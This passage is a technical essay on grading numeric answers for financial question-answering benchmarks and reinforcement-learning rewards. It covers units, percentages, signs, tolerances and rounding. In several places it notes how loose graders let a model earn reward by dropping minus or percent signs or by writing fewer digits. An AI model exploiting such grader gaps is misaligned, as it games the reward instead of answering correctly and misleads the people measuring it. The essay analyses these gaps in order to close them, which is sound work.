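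Three engineers judged a sample of 20 columns that the new script accepted and the old one had rejected. By majority vote, they agreed with the new script on all 20. This is good evidence that the changes restored credit to correct work. It is weaker evidence about false rewards in training, because the agent had never trained against the new script and so had no chance to learn the script's gaps.

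A grader can also check a column of values for a pattern, which it can't do with a single answer. If 178 values are all too small by a factor of exactly 100, the cause is almost certainly the unit. The grader can therefore look for one factor that fits the whole column, and reject the column if only some of the values are off by a factor of 100.

### A narrower rule

For single answers, a grader can keep most of the benefit of the three-candidate rule with fewer of its errors. It needs decimal references for ratios and a flag that separates ratios from amounts. Then it can proceed as follows:

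1. If the reference is an amount, compare it with the answer directly, after any conversion of named scales.
2. If the reference is a ratio and the answer has a percent sign or the word "percent", divide the answer by 100 and compare it with the reference only.
3. If the reference is a ratio and the answer is a bare number, compare it with the reference and with 100 times the reference.

For growth of 0.0881, this accepts 8.81%, 0.0881 and 8.81. It rejects 0.0881%, 881% and 0.000881, so it grades every row of the table above correctly. For revenue of 5,236, it rejects 52.36 and 523,600. TAT-QA's evaluator similarly adds its extra candidate only when the answer has no label.

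The rule doesn't solve the fund fee problem, because a bare 0.85 still passes against 0.0085, whatever the model meant. To close that gap, the grader has to accept bare numbers in only one form, and it will then reject some correctly calculated answers given in the other. I would accept the gap in a benchmark, but it is a bigger problem in a training reward, because the model may learn to leave off the percent sign.

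### Percentage points and basis points

Questions about changes in a rate add another ambiguity, because the answer could be the difference between two percentages, measured in percentage points or basis points, or a percentage change, which divides that difference by the starting value.

In the audit by Zanoli and colleagues, the agent's success rate rose from 22.66% to 32.51% with all their corrections applied. This is a rise of 9.85 percentage points (985 basis points), or a relative increase of 43.5% (9.85 / 22.66 ≈ 0.435). Both 9.85 and 43.5 are reasonable answers to "How much did the success rate rise?", and multiplying or dividing by 100 does not convert one into the other. The reference for such a question has to specify which measure it uses.

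Many people write "rose by 9.85%" when they mean percentage points. Read strictly, that would take 22.66% to only 24.89%. A parser can't detect the difference, since it extracts 9.85 and a percent sign from both phrases. If the question asks for the change in points, it is sensible to accept "9.85%" because the usage is so common. If it asks for the relative change, 9.85% is wrong and won't match the correct answer of 43.5%.

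Basis points need their own conversion, division by 10,000. Without it, the result depends on whether the dataset stores the reference as a percentage or a decimal. If the parser reduces "985 basis points" to 985, the answer passes the three-candidate rule against a reference of 9.85 but fails against 0.0985, although both references mean 9.85%. Ant Group's clean-up step doesn't convert the plain-text answer to a number at all, because its list of removable units includes "percent" but neither "percentage points" nor "basis points".

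## Negative numbers, parentheses and direction of change

Parentheses or a word such as "loss" can replace the minus sign, so a grader that handles scale and percentages correctly can still read the invented company's net loss of (1,284) as a profit. When the question is about a change, the sign also depends on which year's figure the model subtracts from the other.

A better parser solves the notation problem, but it can handle only some of the signs that people express in words. It can't determine the direction of a subtraction, because that depends on the question.

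### How parsers lose the parentheses

SymPy, an algebra library that Ant Group's mathematics grader imports, follows the mathematical conventions for parentheses. It parses "(1,284)" as a pair of numbers, 1 and 284, and "(1284)" as positive 1,284, because parentheses around a single number don't change its value. If a clean-up step removes the comma first, a loss written as "(1,284)" is therefore treated as a profit.

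Other parsers find numbers with a regular expression, a short pattern that describes a piece of text. The table below tests four methods on negative numbers:

- **Digits only** uses the pattern `-?\d+`, an optional hyphen followed by digits, and takes the last match.
- **Digits and commas** uses `-?[\d,]+`.
- **Parentheses check** uses the same pattern, then makes the number negative if `\([\d.\s]+\)` finds parentheses that contain only digits, full stops and spaces.
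- **Direct conversion** is the method in one of Ant Group's comparison functions. It deletes commas and dollar signs and passes the rest to Python's text-to-number conversion.

| Text | Digits only | Digits and commas | Parentheses check | Direct conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,284) | 284 | 1,284 | 1,284 | error |
| (134) | 134 | 134 | -134 | error |
| -1,284 | 284 | -1,284 | -1,284 | -1,284 |
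| -$1,284 | 284 | 1,284 | 1,284 | -1,284 |
| −1,284 (typographic minus) | 284 | 1,284 | 1,284 | error |

The parentheses check is the easiest to trust by mistake, because a programmer who tests it on a small loss such as (134) will see it work. Its pattern doesn't allow a comma, so it fails on (1,284), and losses of a thousand or more are graded as profits.

A failed conversion does less harm than a conversion to the wrong number if it affects only the model's answer. When Ant Group's function cannot convert "(1,284)", it marks the answer wrong, but a model can avoid this false penalty by writing -1,284. The function converts the reference in the same way, so if a dataset stores the reference as the text "(1,284)", the conversion fails every time and even an identical answer gets no credit.

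Dropping the sign from both the reference and the answer causes a different error. The digits-and-commas pattern turns a reference of "(1,284)" into 1,284. The answer "(1,284)" then passes, but so does a profit of 1,284, and the correct answer "-1,284" fails.

A safer pattern for parentheses is `^\$?\(\$?([\d,]+(?:\.\d+)?)%?\)%?$`. It matches (1,284), ($1,284), $(1,284) and (11.65%), and the parser can then remove the commas and make the number negative. Before matching, the parser should strip scale words and replace typographic minus signs with hyphens. The anchors `^` and `$` make the pattern match only if the parentheses enclose the whole answer. Without them, the parser could extract -11.65% from "the loss widened by 134 (11.65%)" and -2024 from "5,236 (2024)".

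Companies often put costs in parentheses in financial statements to show that the reader should subtract them, so parentheses don't always mean a negative quantity. If a table shows cost of sales as (3,100), the cost is 3,100. A model that correctly answers 3,100 will lose credit if the dataset has converted the cell to -3,100.

### Negative references in the comparison step

Correct parsing doesn't help if the tolerance formula assumes a positive reference. Consider these two versions of a 1% tolerance:

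`abs(answer - reference) / reference <= 0.01`

`abs(answer - reference) <= 0.01 * reference`

With a reference of -1,284, the left side of the first formula is never above zero, so every answer passes, including the company's revenue of 5,236. In the second formula, the right side is -12.84 and the left side can't be negative, so every answer fails, including -1,284.

Both formulas need the absolute value of the reference, which is its size without the sign. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of synthetic financial problems, divides by this value. An answer of the right size with the wrong sign is then off by 200%, far outside the benchmark's 5% tolerance.

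### Signs in words

If the reference answer is -1,284, "a net loss of 1,284" is correct, but a parser that extracts only the number gets 1,284, and the answer is marked wrong. "Net result decreased by 134" fails in the same way if the reference is -134. If the dataset instead stores the size of the decrease as 134, the correct sentence passes, but so does "net result increased by 134".

A program that uses a list of words such as "loss" and "decreased" to make numbers negative can get the sign wrong. The list works for "net result decreased by 134" but is less reliable for "net loss increased by 134", which describes the same change, because "loss" makes the number negative while "increased" suggests a positive one. The list also makes the number negative in "net loss decreased by 134", although the net result improved by 134. An answer such as "a net loss of (1,284)" shows the sign twice,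 with the word and with the parentheses, and a program that applies both will report a profit.

Using a language model as the parser doesn't solve this automatically. Xie and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to extract final answers from written solutions. They instruct it to copy numbers exactly and keep the sign, and they forbid changing "-0.2636" into "2636.0". A parser that follows these instructions will still extract 134 from "decreased by 134". They also instruct it to remove commas, dollar signs and percent signs as formatting, but the prompt has no rule for parentheses, so anyone who reuses it on company accounts should add one.

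Grading is more reliable when the model is asked for a signed number in its marked final answer and the grader ignores the surrounding sentence. The model can still explain the result in words.

### New minus old or old minus new

People usually calculate a change as the new value minus the old one. The invented company's revenue therefore changed by 5,236 - 4,812 = 424. Subtracting in the other order gives -424, which is wrong for a question about the change from 2023 to 2024 but reasonable for "the difference between 2023 and 2024".

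Whether a sign is wrong can depend on how the question defines the change. In one error that Xie and colleagues report, GPT-5-mini calculated "new - original" and got about -0.123. The reference solution used old minus new, so the reviewers recorded a sign error. The model followed the more common convention, so calling this an error is fair only if the question made clear that it wanted old minus new, for instance by asking for the size of a decrease.

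Another ambiguous question appears in *FinanceReasoning*, which asks for "the change in total cost of revenue between 2019 and 2018". Cost of revenue was 48,881 in 2019 and 51,896 in 2018, and the reference answer is -5.81. At least four answers are defensible:

| Reading | Amount | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| From 2018 to 2019 | -3,015 | -5.81% |
| From 2019 to 2018, in the order of the question | 3,015 | 6.17% |

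The benchmark's annotators changed "change" to "percentage change", which rules out the two amounts. They kept "between 2019 and 2018", so a reader has to infer the direction from the usual practice of measuring change forward in time. Writing "from 2018 to 2019" would have removed that ambiguity.

In the table, reversing the direction changes only the sign of an amount, but it changes both the sign and the base of a percentage, so 5.81 becomes 6.17. A grader that ignores signs and has a tolerance of 1% will accept the reversed amount but reject the reversed percentage.

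### When a loss widens

Growth rates are harder to interpret when the starting value is negative. The invented company lost 1,150 in 2023 and 1,284 in 2024. Its net result changed by -1,284 - (-1,150) = -134, so the company did worse.

The usual formula divides the change by the old value, so -134 / -1,150 gives +11.65%, which looks like an improvement. Dividing by the absolute value of the old value gives -134 / 1,150, or -11.65%, which shows the direction correctly. The two formulas give the same answer whenever the old value is positive, so a programmer who tests a grader only on revenue won't notice the difference.

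A FinQA-style program, "subtract(-1284, -1150), divide(#0, -1150)", follows the usual formula for percentage change and stores 0.1165. An annotator who overlooks the parentheses and enters both losses as positive numbers gets the same 0.1165, because the two missing signs cancel. The change in dollars, however, comes out as 134 instead of -134.

The next table shows how three comparisons treat answers to the question "By what percentage did net result change from 2023 to 2024?" The parser extracts the number and converts the percentage to a decimal, but it ignores the words.

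| Answer | Correct? | Reference 0.1165 | Reference -0.1165 | Sign ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.65% | by the usual formula | pass | fail | pass |
| -11.65% | by the absolute-value formula | fail | pass | pass |
| The loss widened by 11.65% | yes | pass | fail | pass |
| The loss narrowed by 11.65% | no | pass | fail | pass |

A grader that uses either signed reference rejects at least one of the three defensible answers. A grader that ignores the sign accepts all three, but it also accepts the wrong statement that the loss narrowed. With -0.1165 as the reference, the grader rejects that statement only because its number has no minus sign, and it rejects the correct statement for the same reason.

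The problem is worse when a company moves from a loss to a profit. If the invented company had earned 230 in 2024, its result would have improved by 1,380, and the usual formula would give -120%. Many companies print "n/m" ("not meaningful") instead of a percentage in such cases. A dataset builder can also avoid the percentage by removing growth questions with a negative base or by asking for the change in dollars.

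### FinanceMath's comparison, which ignores signs

The simplest way to avoid false penalties over signs is to compare only absolute values. *FinanceReasoning* reports that an earlier benchmark, *FinanceMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), disregards both units and signs. *FinanceMATH* presents 1,200 problems that require college-level finance knowledge, and describes its grading as rule-based matching between the extracted answer and the reference.

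One of the problems asks for the three-year return of a fund that gained 14%, lost 10% and then lost 2%. The return is 1.14 × 0.90 × 0.98 - 1 = 0.00548, or 0.548%, and the reference answer is 0.548. A grader that ignores signs also accepts -0.548, a loss of the same size.

How much more FinanceMath's grader accepts depends on what "disregards units" covers. If the grader only drops unit words and symbols, 0.548 million passes. If it also ignores powers of ten, so do 548 and -548, although the fund barely moved. The second reading is plausible because *FinanceReasoning* gives 0.01, 10 and 1% as an example of answers that relaxed evaluation treats as equivalent. The first two differ by a factor of 1,000. Anyone who reuses the grader should test it on all of these values.

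This leniency has a reasonable justification. FinanceMath's prompt specifies only "a numeric value", and each reference is the bare number that an annotator's program returns. The prompt doesn't specify whether to write a decrease of 134 as 134 or -134, or a cost as a positive or negative number. With a strict comparison, the score would depend partly on whether the model happened to use the annotator's sign convention. Zhao and colleagues estimate from case studies that their matching rules introduce errors of around 2%, but they don't report how much of this comes from accepting wrong answers and how much from rejecting correct ones.

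Ignoring signs is a problem when the sign is the most important part of the answer. Another FinanceMath problem asks how Company A's total liabilities change when it raises its stake in Company B from 15% to 50%, under an accounting method that adds A's share of B's liabilities to its own. In 2018, A held only a passive stake and reported its own liabilities of 1,200. In 2019, it reports its own 900 plus half of B's 650, or 1,225. Liabilities rise by 25, but a grader that ignores signs would also accept -25. It would also accept a profit of 1,284 for the invented company, so it can't be used to test whether a model understands accounting parentheses.

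*FinanceReasoning* takes the stricter approach. Its revised questions specify signs, units, percentage formats and decimal places, and its grader allows an error of only 0.2%. Specifying these details takes annotators more work, but it makes the strict comparison fairer because the model is given the required form.

For a dataset whose questions can't be rewritten, a flag on each record is a good compromise. The grader compares signs by default and ignores them only if the flag shows that the question leaves the sign convention open, as in "By how much did costs decrease?" It would still compare signs for questions about net result, cash flow or the change from one named year to another. The flag should not be used for questions about growth from a negative base, where the two signs can suggest opposite conclusions.

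### How often models get the sign wrong

The cost of ignoring signs depends partly on how often models make real sign errors. Xie and colleagues took a random sample of 200 FinChain questions, gave them to six models and sorted the errors by hand:

| Model | Sign or direction errors | Unit or precision errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2 (1.0%) | 3 (1.5%) | 39 (19.5%) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 1 (0.5%) | 3 (1.5%) | 59 (29.5%) |
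| Fin-R1 | 1 (0.5%) | 9 (4.5%) | 122 (61.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 1 (0.5%) | 4 (2.0%) | 132 (66.0%) |
| Mathstral | 4 (2.0%) | 12 (6.0%) | 153 (76.5%) |
| Finance-Qwen | 0 (0.0%) | 4 (2.0%) | 180 (90.0%) |

Across the six models, 9 of 1,200 answers (0.75%) had a sign or direction error, and 35 (2.9%) had a unit or precision error. Most of the other mistakes were in the calculation or the choice of method.

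These counts are too small to rank the models, because even zero errors in 200 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The reviewers labelled each answer only with its main fault, so an answer with the wrong formula and the wrong sign might not count as a sign error. This may be why Finance-Qwen, which got 90% of the questions wrong, has no recorded sign errors.

The unit column needs similar care because it includes precision errors. In one of its examples, a model rounded 175.5 credits down to 175, an error unrelated to thousands or percentages.

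FinChain's questions come from templates that state the inputs directly, so they test financial reasoning separately from reading documents. A model therefore has few chances to misread parentheses in a table, and sign errors could be more common on real company accounts. Ignoring signs when grading a benchmark like FinChain would probably change the scores very little. It would be a greater concern in training, where a model could drop minus signs without losing any reward.

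### A task where the sign is the answer

In one recent benchmark, many of the correct answers differ from a number in the input only in sign. The FinReason Cup 2026, a competition held with the IEEE Big Data conference, includes a task based on three automated audit rules. The rules check filings in XBRL, a format that labels each reported number with its meaning and period. For each case, a system must return the value the filing reports and the value it should have reported under the rule.

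The "Negative Values" rule lists items that should not be negative and flags filings in which they are. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, examined the published practice cases. In all 110 cases from this rule, the second value was the first with its sign reversed, compared with only 1 of 120 and 6 of 102 from the other two rules.

A program can exploit this without understanding the accounts. The organisers tested one that finds the reported value and always reverses its sign, without doing any addition. It answered 135 of the 680 development cases correctly (19.85%). A baseline that added up the components of each total scored 31.76%.

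The pattern also affects how to interpret the competition's error labels. A system gets an "extraction error" if its reported value is wrong, and a "calculation error" if its reported value is right but its second value is wrong. In a Negative Values case, a system with the right reported value only has to reverse the sign. Calculation errors should therefore be very rare in these cases, yet the best systems made most of their calculation errors there.

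Beskorovainyi uses the published scores to show that the two joint winners' errors on Negative Values cases were mostly calculation errors. One winner made 14 errors on these cases but only 3 extraction or formatting errors across the whole test, so at least 11 of the 14 were calculation errors. It made only 12 calculation errors in total. By the same subtraction, at least 12 of the other winner's 13 errors on these cases were calculation errors. Of the 23 ranked entries, 22 must have made at least one calculation error on these cases.

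Beskorovainyi suggests two explanations. The official judge, a language model that sometimes classifies errors differently from the competition's rule-based grader, may have accepted a wrong reported value and so counted a reading error as a calculation error. Or the system may have added up components when it only needed to reverse the sign. Calling this mistake in method a calculation error seems fair, even if every sum was correct.

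The argument depends on the pattern in the practice cases also holding in the test, whose answers are not public. This is likely, given what the rule checks and the lack of exceptions among the 110 cases. Beskorovainyi proposes an additional score for the second value, using only cases where the first matches the reference, which would keep reading errors out of the calculation score.

A grader that ignored signs would let a system return the reported value twice and, if the pattern holds, pass every Negative Values case in which it had found the right number. Negative Values cases make up 162 of the test's 680 cases, or nearly a quarter.

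## Choosing a tolerance and handling rounding

After settling scale, percentages and signs, a grader must decide how far an answer can be from the reference and still count as correct. It has to allow some gap, because a model that rounds revenue growth from 8.81% to 8.8% hasn't made a mistake. But a wrong calculation can also produce a number close to the reference, sometimes closer than a correct answer that the model has rounded.

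### The formulas

In these formulas, `a` is the model's answer and `r` is the reference answer:

| Rule | The answer passes if |
|---|---|
| Exact match after rounding to `d` decimals | `round(a, d) == round(r, d)` |
| Relative tolerance `t` | `abs(a - r) <= t * abs(r)` |
| Absolute tolerance `c` | `abs(a - r) <= c` |
| Relative or absolute | `abs(a - r) <= max(t * abs(r), c)` |

Exact match after rounding differs from the other three because it doesn't measure the gap between the numbers. At two decimals, 0.0851 and 0.0949 match, since both become 0.09, but 0.0849 and 0.0851 don't, although they are about 50 times closer together.

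The last rule joins the two tolerances with "or", so the wider one always decides. They are equally wide when the reference is `c / t`. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01 and a relative tolerance of 1%, that point is 1. The relative tolerance governs larger references, and the absolute tolerance governs smaller ones. Here are the accepted sets for three references:

| Rule | Growth, 0.0881 | Revenue, 5,236 | Zero |
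|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% relative | 0.0879 to 0.0883 | 5,225.53 to 5,246.47 | only 0 |
| 1% relative | 0.0872 to 0.0890 | 5,183.64 to 5,288.36 | only 0 |
| 0.01 absolute | 0.0781 to 0.0981 | 5,235.99 to 5,236.01 | -0.01 to 0.01 |
| 1% relative or 0.01 absolute | 0.0781 to 0.0981 | 5,183.64 to 5,288.36 | -0.01 to 0.01 |

Python has a built-in function for the combined rule, `math.isclose`. Its default relative tolerance is one billionth and its default absolute tolerance is zero, so a programmer who forgets to set them gets a grader that rejects almost any rounded answer. Unlike the formula above, the function multiplies the relative tolerance by the larger of the two numbers instead of by the reference, as SonarSource's *RSPEC 6727* shows. At 1%, this raises the upper limit for revenue from 5,288.36 to 5,288.89, which rarely matters.

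### How much error rounding causes

Rounding to `d` decimals moves a number by at most half a unit in the last place, or 0.5 × 10^-d. Dividing by the size of the number gives the largest possible relative error:

`0.5 * 10**(-d) / abs(r)`

Rounding to two decimals can change any number by up to 0.005, so the maximum relative error grows as the number shrinks. It is about 0.0001% for revenue of 5,236 and 5.7% for growth of 0.0881. That growth figure rounds to 0.09, which is 2.2% too high. A fund fee of 0.0085 rounds to 0.01, which is almost 18% too high.

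Rounding affects percentages less because people round them after multiplying by 100. The answer 8.81% has two decimals, but as a decimal it is 0.0881, which has four, so its relative rounding error is at most about 0.06%. A prompt that asks for "two decimals" should therefore specify whether the answer is a percentage or a decimal.

Significant digits, counted from the first digit that isn't zero, are often easier to think in. Rounding to two significant digits causes an error of up to about 5%, three digits up to 0.5% and four digits up to 0.05%. The error can be largest for numbers that start with 1, because the same rounding step is a larger share of a smaller number.

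The tolerance determines how many significant digits a model needs to write. At 1%, three digits are always enough, and two are enough if the first digit is 5 or higher. At 0.2%, a model needs four digits, or three if the first two digits are 25 or higher. For example, growth of 10.449% correctly rounds to 10.4% at three digits, but this is 0.47% below the exact value and fails the 0.2% tolerance.

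If the correct growth figure is 0.0881, an answer of 8.8% has a relative error of 0.11% and passes at either tolerance, while an answer of 9% has a relative error of 2.2% and fails at both.

### From five decimals to a 1% margin

FinQA's official script takes a program from the model instead of a written answer, runs it, rounds the result to five decimals and checks whether it exactly matches the stored result. For the invented company's growth, a correct program gives 0.08811, the same as the reference program. Requiring an exact match does little harm here because a computer does the arithmetic and the rounding for both results.

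Reusing the rule for written answers does a lot of harm because the rule rejects 8.81% when the reference is 0.08811, as do the mathematics graders that use the three-candidate rule.

BizBench, a benchmark of business and finance questions that Krumdick and colleagues published in 2024, allows a margin of 1%. *FinanceReasoning* calls this relaxed and reduces the margin to 0.2%. One of its examples supports the change. The question asks for the price of a two-year bond with a face value of €1,000, and the reference answer is 854.466. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrongly added a risk premium to the first year's interest rate and answered 851.299. This answer is only 0.37% too low, so it passes at 1% but fails at 0.2%.

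The narrower margin still allows for correct rounding. The bond question asks for three decimals, and rounding to three decimals changes an answer of 0.25 or more by at most 0.2%.

Scores can rise under a narrower margin if the questions and other grading criteria also change. On CodeFinQA, a part of BizBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.88% on the original questions under the relaxed criteria and 87.42% on the revised questions under the strict ones. The annotators had revised 113 of the 795 questions (14.2%), so those edits can explain at most about 14 of the 27 points gained. A narrower margin can't raise a score by itself, so much of the remaining gain probably came from the other changes to the criteria, which specified units, percentage formats and signs.

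### The OpenEnv FinQA reward

OpenEnv is an open framework for environments for training models by reinforcement learning. One of these environments is called FinQA, but it isn't the dataset of that name. It has 290 questions, written for Snorkel AI, about the annual reports of 22 companies. The model looks up figures in a database and submits an answer.

Snorkel AI's *Building FinQA* (2026) explains that the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference within a tolerance and 0 otherwise. Before comparing the two, the program normalises percentages, fractions, thousands separators and negative numbers in parentheses. Hugging Face's documentation page, *FinQA Environment*, gives the tolerance as 1% relative or 0.01 absolute.

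For amounts above 1, this is the same as BizBench's error margin. Below 1, the absolute tolerance applies. Most growth rates, margins and shares are below 1 when a dataset stores them as decimals, so the tolerance for these questions is one percentage point.

The combined rule accepts a common mistake. If a model divides the revenue increase of 424 by 2024 revenue instead of 2023 revenue, it gets 0.0810 instead of 0.0881. This answer is 8.1% too low, so it fails a relative tolerance of 1%, but it passes the combined rule because the difference is only 0.0071. In GRPO training, if the answers in a group were split between these two calculations, they would all earn the reward, and the model would learn nothing about which year to divide by.

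The table compares several answers with a reference of 0.0881. It includes an absolute tolerance of 1.0, which appears in an early description of the environment:

| Answer | How the model got it | 0.2% relative | 1% relative | 1% relative or 0.01 absolute | 1% relative or 1.0 absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | rounded to one decimal | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 9% | rounded to a whole percent | fail | fail | pass | pass |
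| 8.33% | rounded both revenues first | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 8.10% | divided by the wrong year | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 0% | no calculation | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| -8.81% | subtracted the wrong way round | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Even with an absolute tolerance of 0.01, an answer of 0 passes for any reference between -0.01 and 0.01. If the reference is within 0.005 of zero, the same number with the opposite sign also passes. In the FinQA dataset's Entergy Texas record, where the two stored answers differ in sign, either would pass.

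This assumes that the program compares ratios as decimals. If it converted them to percentages first, 8.10 and 8.81 would differ by 0.71 and the wrong answer would fail. The documentation mentions percentages but not the direction of the conversion. Anyone who uses the environment can check by submitting 0.0810 to a question whose reference answer is 0.0881.

The figure of 1.0 comes from an automated review of bhavishya-pohani's (2026) proposal, made in January 2026, to add the environment to OpenEnv. The proposal mentions only a 1% tolerance, but the review tool, Greptile, summarised the code as "1% tolerance + 1.0 abs diff". If the plus sign means "or", as in the last column of the table, an answer of 0 would be rewarded for almost every ratio. If it means "and", the rule would be stricter than 1% alone, because an answer for revenue of 5,236 would have to lie between 5,235 and 5,237.

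A later training run gives some evidence against the lenient reading. Daytona, a company that provides isolated computing environments, used GRPO to train the open model Qwen3-14B on these questions. One question asked for the percentage change in insurance premiums from 5,093 to 5,007, which is -0.0169. The model answered 0.0169 in all 19 attempts that Daytona examined, and Daytona lists them all as failures. The two numbers differ by 0.0338, so an "or" rule with a tolerance of 1.0 would have accepted every attempt if it compared decimals. The failures fit both the documented tolerance of 0.01 and the "and" reading.

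Daytona's examples of successful answers suggest that the model doesn't need a margin of one percentage point:

| Calculation | Exact result | Model's answer | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (648,125 - 611,289) / 611,289 | 0.06026 | 0.0599 | 0.60% |
| 429 / 1,409 | 0.30447 | 0.304 | 0.15% |
| 9,638 / 20,461 | 0.47104 | 0.4708 | 0.05% |
| 2,962 / 8,752 | 0.33844 | 0.3385 | 0.02% |

All four answers pass at 1%, and all but the first pass at 0.2%. The first is a small arithmetic error, since no ordinary rounding turns 0.06026 into 0.0599. Exact match after rounding to four decimals would reject all four. The choice between 0.2% and 1% therefore affects real answers, though we can't estimate how often such errors occur from four hand-picked examples.

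An absolute tolerance is still useful for very small ratios. If growth is 0.317%, an answer of 0.3% is correct to one decimal place but 5.4% too low in relative terms. Deriving the tolerance from the permitted rounding solves this. For percentages with one decimal place, half a unit in the last place is 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005 as a decimal. A rule of 1% relative or 0.0005 absolute accepts 0.3% here. For growth of 0.0881, it accepts 8.8% and rejects every other answer in the table above.

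### When 1% is a lot of money

A relative tolerance has the opposite weakness, because the range of accepted answers widens with the amount. The first calculation in the last table uses Walmart's revenue of $648,125 million. A 1% tolerance accepts any answer within about $6.5 billion of that figure.

A company's figures often change by less than 1% from one year to the next. Entergy Texas's net revenue changed by 0.32% from 2007 to 2008, so a model that reads the wrong year's column passes with BizBench's margin. A margin of 0.2% would catch the mistake. *FINCHAIN*'s 5% margin would make the problem much more common in questions about real accounts. The chip supplier's revenue rose by 3.9%, from 2,973,536 to 3,090,325, so either year's figure would be accepted in place of the other.

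Restated figures cause the same problem. Companies sometimes correct an earlier year's results in a later report. Suppose the invented company lowers its 2023 revenue from 4,812 to 4,790. The two figures differ by less than half a percent, so a grader with a 1% margin accepts either one. A grader with a 0.2% margin accepts only one, but then the question has to specify which report it is about. Otherwise, a model that correctly copies the figure from the other report loses the reward.

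A grader hardly needs a tolerance for questions that ask only for a printed figure. The model has nothing to calculate, so the only acceptable difference is rounding.

The verification system in *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits a model's answer into claims and checks each one against the company's filing. When a claim involves a calculation, the system recomputes it and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding. It caught 90.2% of false claims overall, but only 71.4% in a separate test on 50 claims with wrong values within 5% of the truth. It mostly missed differences of up to 0.3 percentage points and amounts within 2% of the right figure.

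Adding numeric thresholds raised the share the system caught to 89%, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. In a grader, these false alarms would mean penalizing correct answers. Restated figures already accounted for 31% of the system's false alarms, because the evidence contained both the old and the new value.

These results support the point that a check that performs well on ordinary errors can perform much worse on near misses, so a grader's test set should include near misses. The results can't be used to choose a tolerance, because Guo and colleagues don't give the thresholds they tested, and their system has to find the right figure in a filing, while a grader already has the reference answer. The sample is also small enough, at 50 claims, that chance alone could move the result by about 12 points in either direction. The actual number of claims must have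 been different, since 71.4% of 50 isn't a whole number.

### Rounding before the last step

A model that rounds too early can end up with a much larger error than one that rounds only the final answer. To calculate growth, it might first divide 5,236 by 4,812 and round the result from 1.0881 to 1.09, which changes the ratio by less than 0.2%. After subtracting 1, the model gets 9% instead of 8.81%, a relative error of more than 2%. The relative error grows because the subtraction leaves the absolute error unchanged but makes the number much smaller.

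Rounding the inputs can cause a larger error. With revenues rounded to $5.2 million and $4.8 million, growth comes out as 8.33%, which is 5.4% too low in relative terms. A model could easily use rounded figures if it took them from the text instead of the table.

Adding gains and losses has a similar effect. One problem in *FinanceReasoning* is to calculate the three-month return on a soybean futures trade. The price gain is 1.387%, the cost of switching to a later contract is 0.684% and the interest is 0.150%, for a total return of 0.853%. A model that rounds each part to two decimals gets 1.39 - 0.68 + 0.15 = 0.86%. The method is right and each part is correctly rounded, but the total is 0.8% too high in relative terms, so it passes with a 1% tolerance and fails with a 0.2% tolerance.

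The two margins give different results for this answer, as they did for the bond price, but here the wider margin seems fairer. No single relative tolerance can accept the soybean answer, which is 0.8% off, and reject the bond price, which is 0.37% off. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 does both, but it requires the bond price to be correct to about 0.001%. A better remedy is to tell the model to keep full precision until the last step, or to let it calculate with code, so that a strict margin penalises fewer correct methods.

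### Rounded references and references of zero

Sometimes the reference is less precise than the model's answer. If a dataset stores the invented company's growth as 9%, a model that gives the more exact answer of 8.81% has a relative error of 2.1% and fails a 1% tolerance, while a model that rounds to 9% passes. FinQA's written answers include several such values, like -5% for -5.315%.

If the reference answer is rounded, the tolerance must be at least half a unit in its last digit, or the grader may reject correct answers that are more precise. For a reference of 9%, that means accepting everything from 8.5% to 9.5%. This range admits some wrong answers, so it is better to recalculate the reference from the source figures and store it unrounded.

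A reference answer of zero needs an absolute tolerance, because a relative tolerance of any size allows no deviation from zero. A program that divides the difference by the reference will also fail with an error. A model that calculates correctly in code can then lose the reward, because computers store most decimals only approximately. In Python, for example, 0.3 - 0.1 - 0.2 gives about -0.00000000000000003 instead of zero. An absolute tolerance such as 0.000001 accepts such results without letting real errors through. For a ratio, the tolerance of 0.0005 derived above also works.

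### Comparing at the coarser precision

A grader can also set its tolerance from the number of decimal places reported. It counts the decimal places in the answer and in the reference, takes the smaller count, and accepts a difference of up to half a unit in that place. If the answer is 8.8% and the reference is 8.81%, the smaller count is one, so the allowed difference is 0.05 percentage points. If the answer is 9%, the smaller count is zero, so the allowed difference is 0.5 percentage points.

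This rule accepts correct rounding at any precision and still rejects the wrong-year answer of 8.10%. That answer has two decimals, so it has to be within 0.005 percentage points of the correct 8.81%. Rounding it to 8% doesn't help, because 8% is 0.81 points away and the limit for a whole-number percentage is 0.5.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, allowing an error of half a unit in the last decimal place works better than a fixed tolerance. A company's operating margin rose 1.14 percentage points, from 10.8/49.1 to 12.1/52.3. They count 1.1 as correct and 1.2 as a rounding error. A relative tolerance of 1% rejects both, since even 1.1 is 3.5% too low. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 accepts both when the answers are compared as decimals, because it allows an error of a full percentage point. At one decimal place, half a unit is 0.05 points, so 1.1 passes and 1.2 fails.

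The rule has a serious loophole because a model can widen the tolerance by writing fewer digits. An answer of 0 has no decimals, so the allowed difference is 0.5, and the answer passes for a reference of 0.0881 or any other ratio up to 0.5. A grader that uses this rule as a training reward needs a minimum precision, such as two significant digits or the number of decimals specified in the question. With a minimum of two significant digits and a reference of 0.0881, 8.8% passes, while 9% and 0 fail.

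The parser also has to count the digits before it converts the text to a number. Otherwise, 9.00% becomes 9.0 and gets a wider tolerance than its two decimals justify. Whole numbers that end in zeros remain ambiguous. "$5.2 million" has one decimal and matches revenue of $5.236 million, but "5,200 thousand" is the same amount with no decimals, and it fails. If the grader treats the final zeros as rounding, it accepts both, but it also allows an error of 50 in a figure of 5,200 that may be exact.

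## Using a language model to judge the match

A *model judge* is a language model asked whether an answer matches the reference answer. It usually receives the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Unlike a rule that counts decimal places, it can use the wording around the number. For example, if the reference is 5,236 thousand dollars and the answer is "revenue was about 5,200 thousand dollars", the word "about" indicates that the zeros come from rounding.

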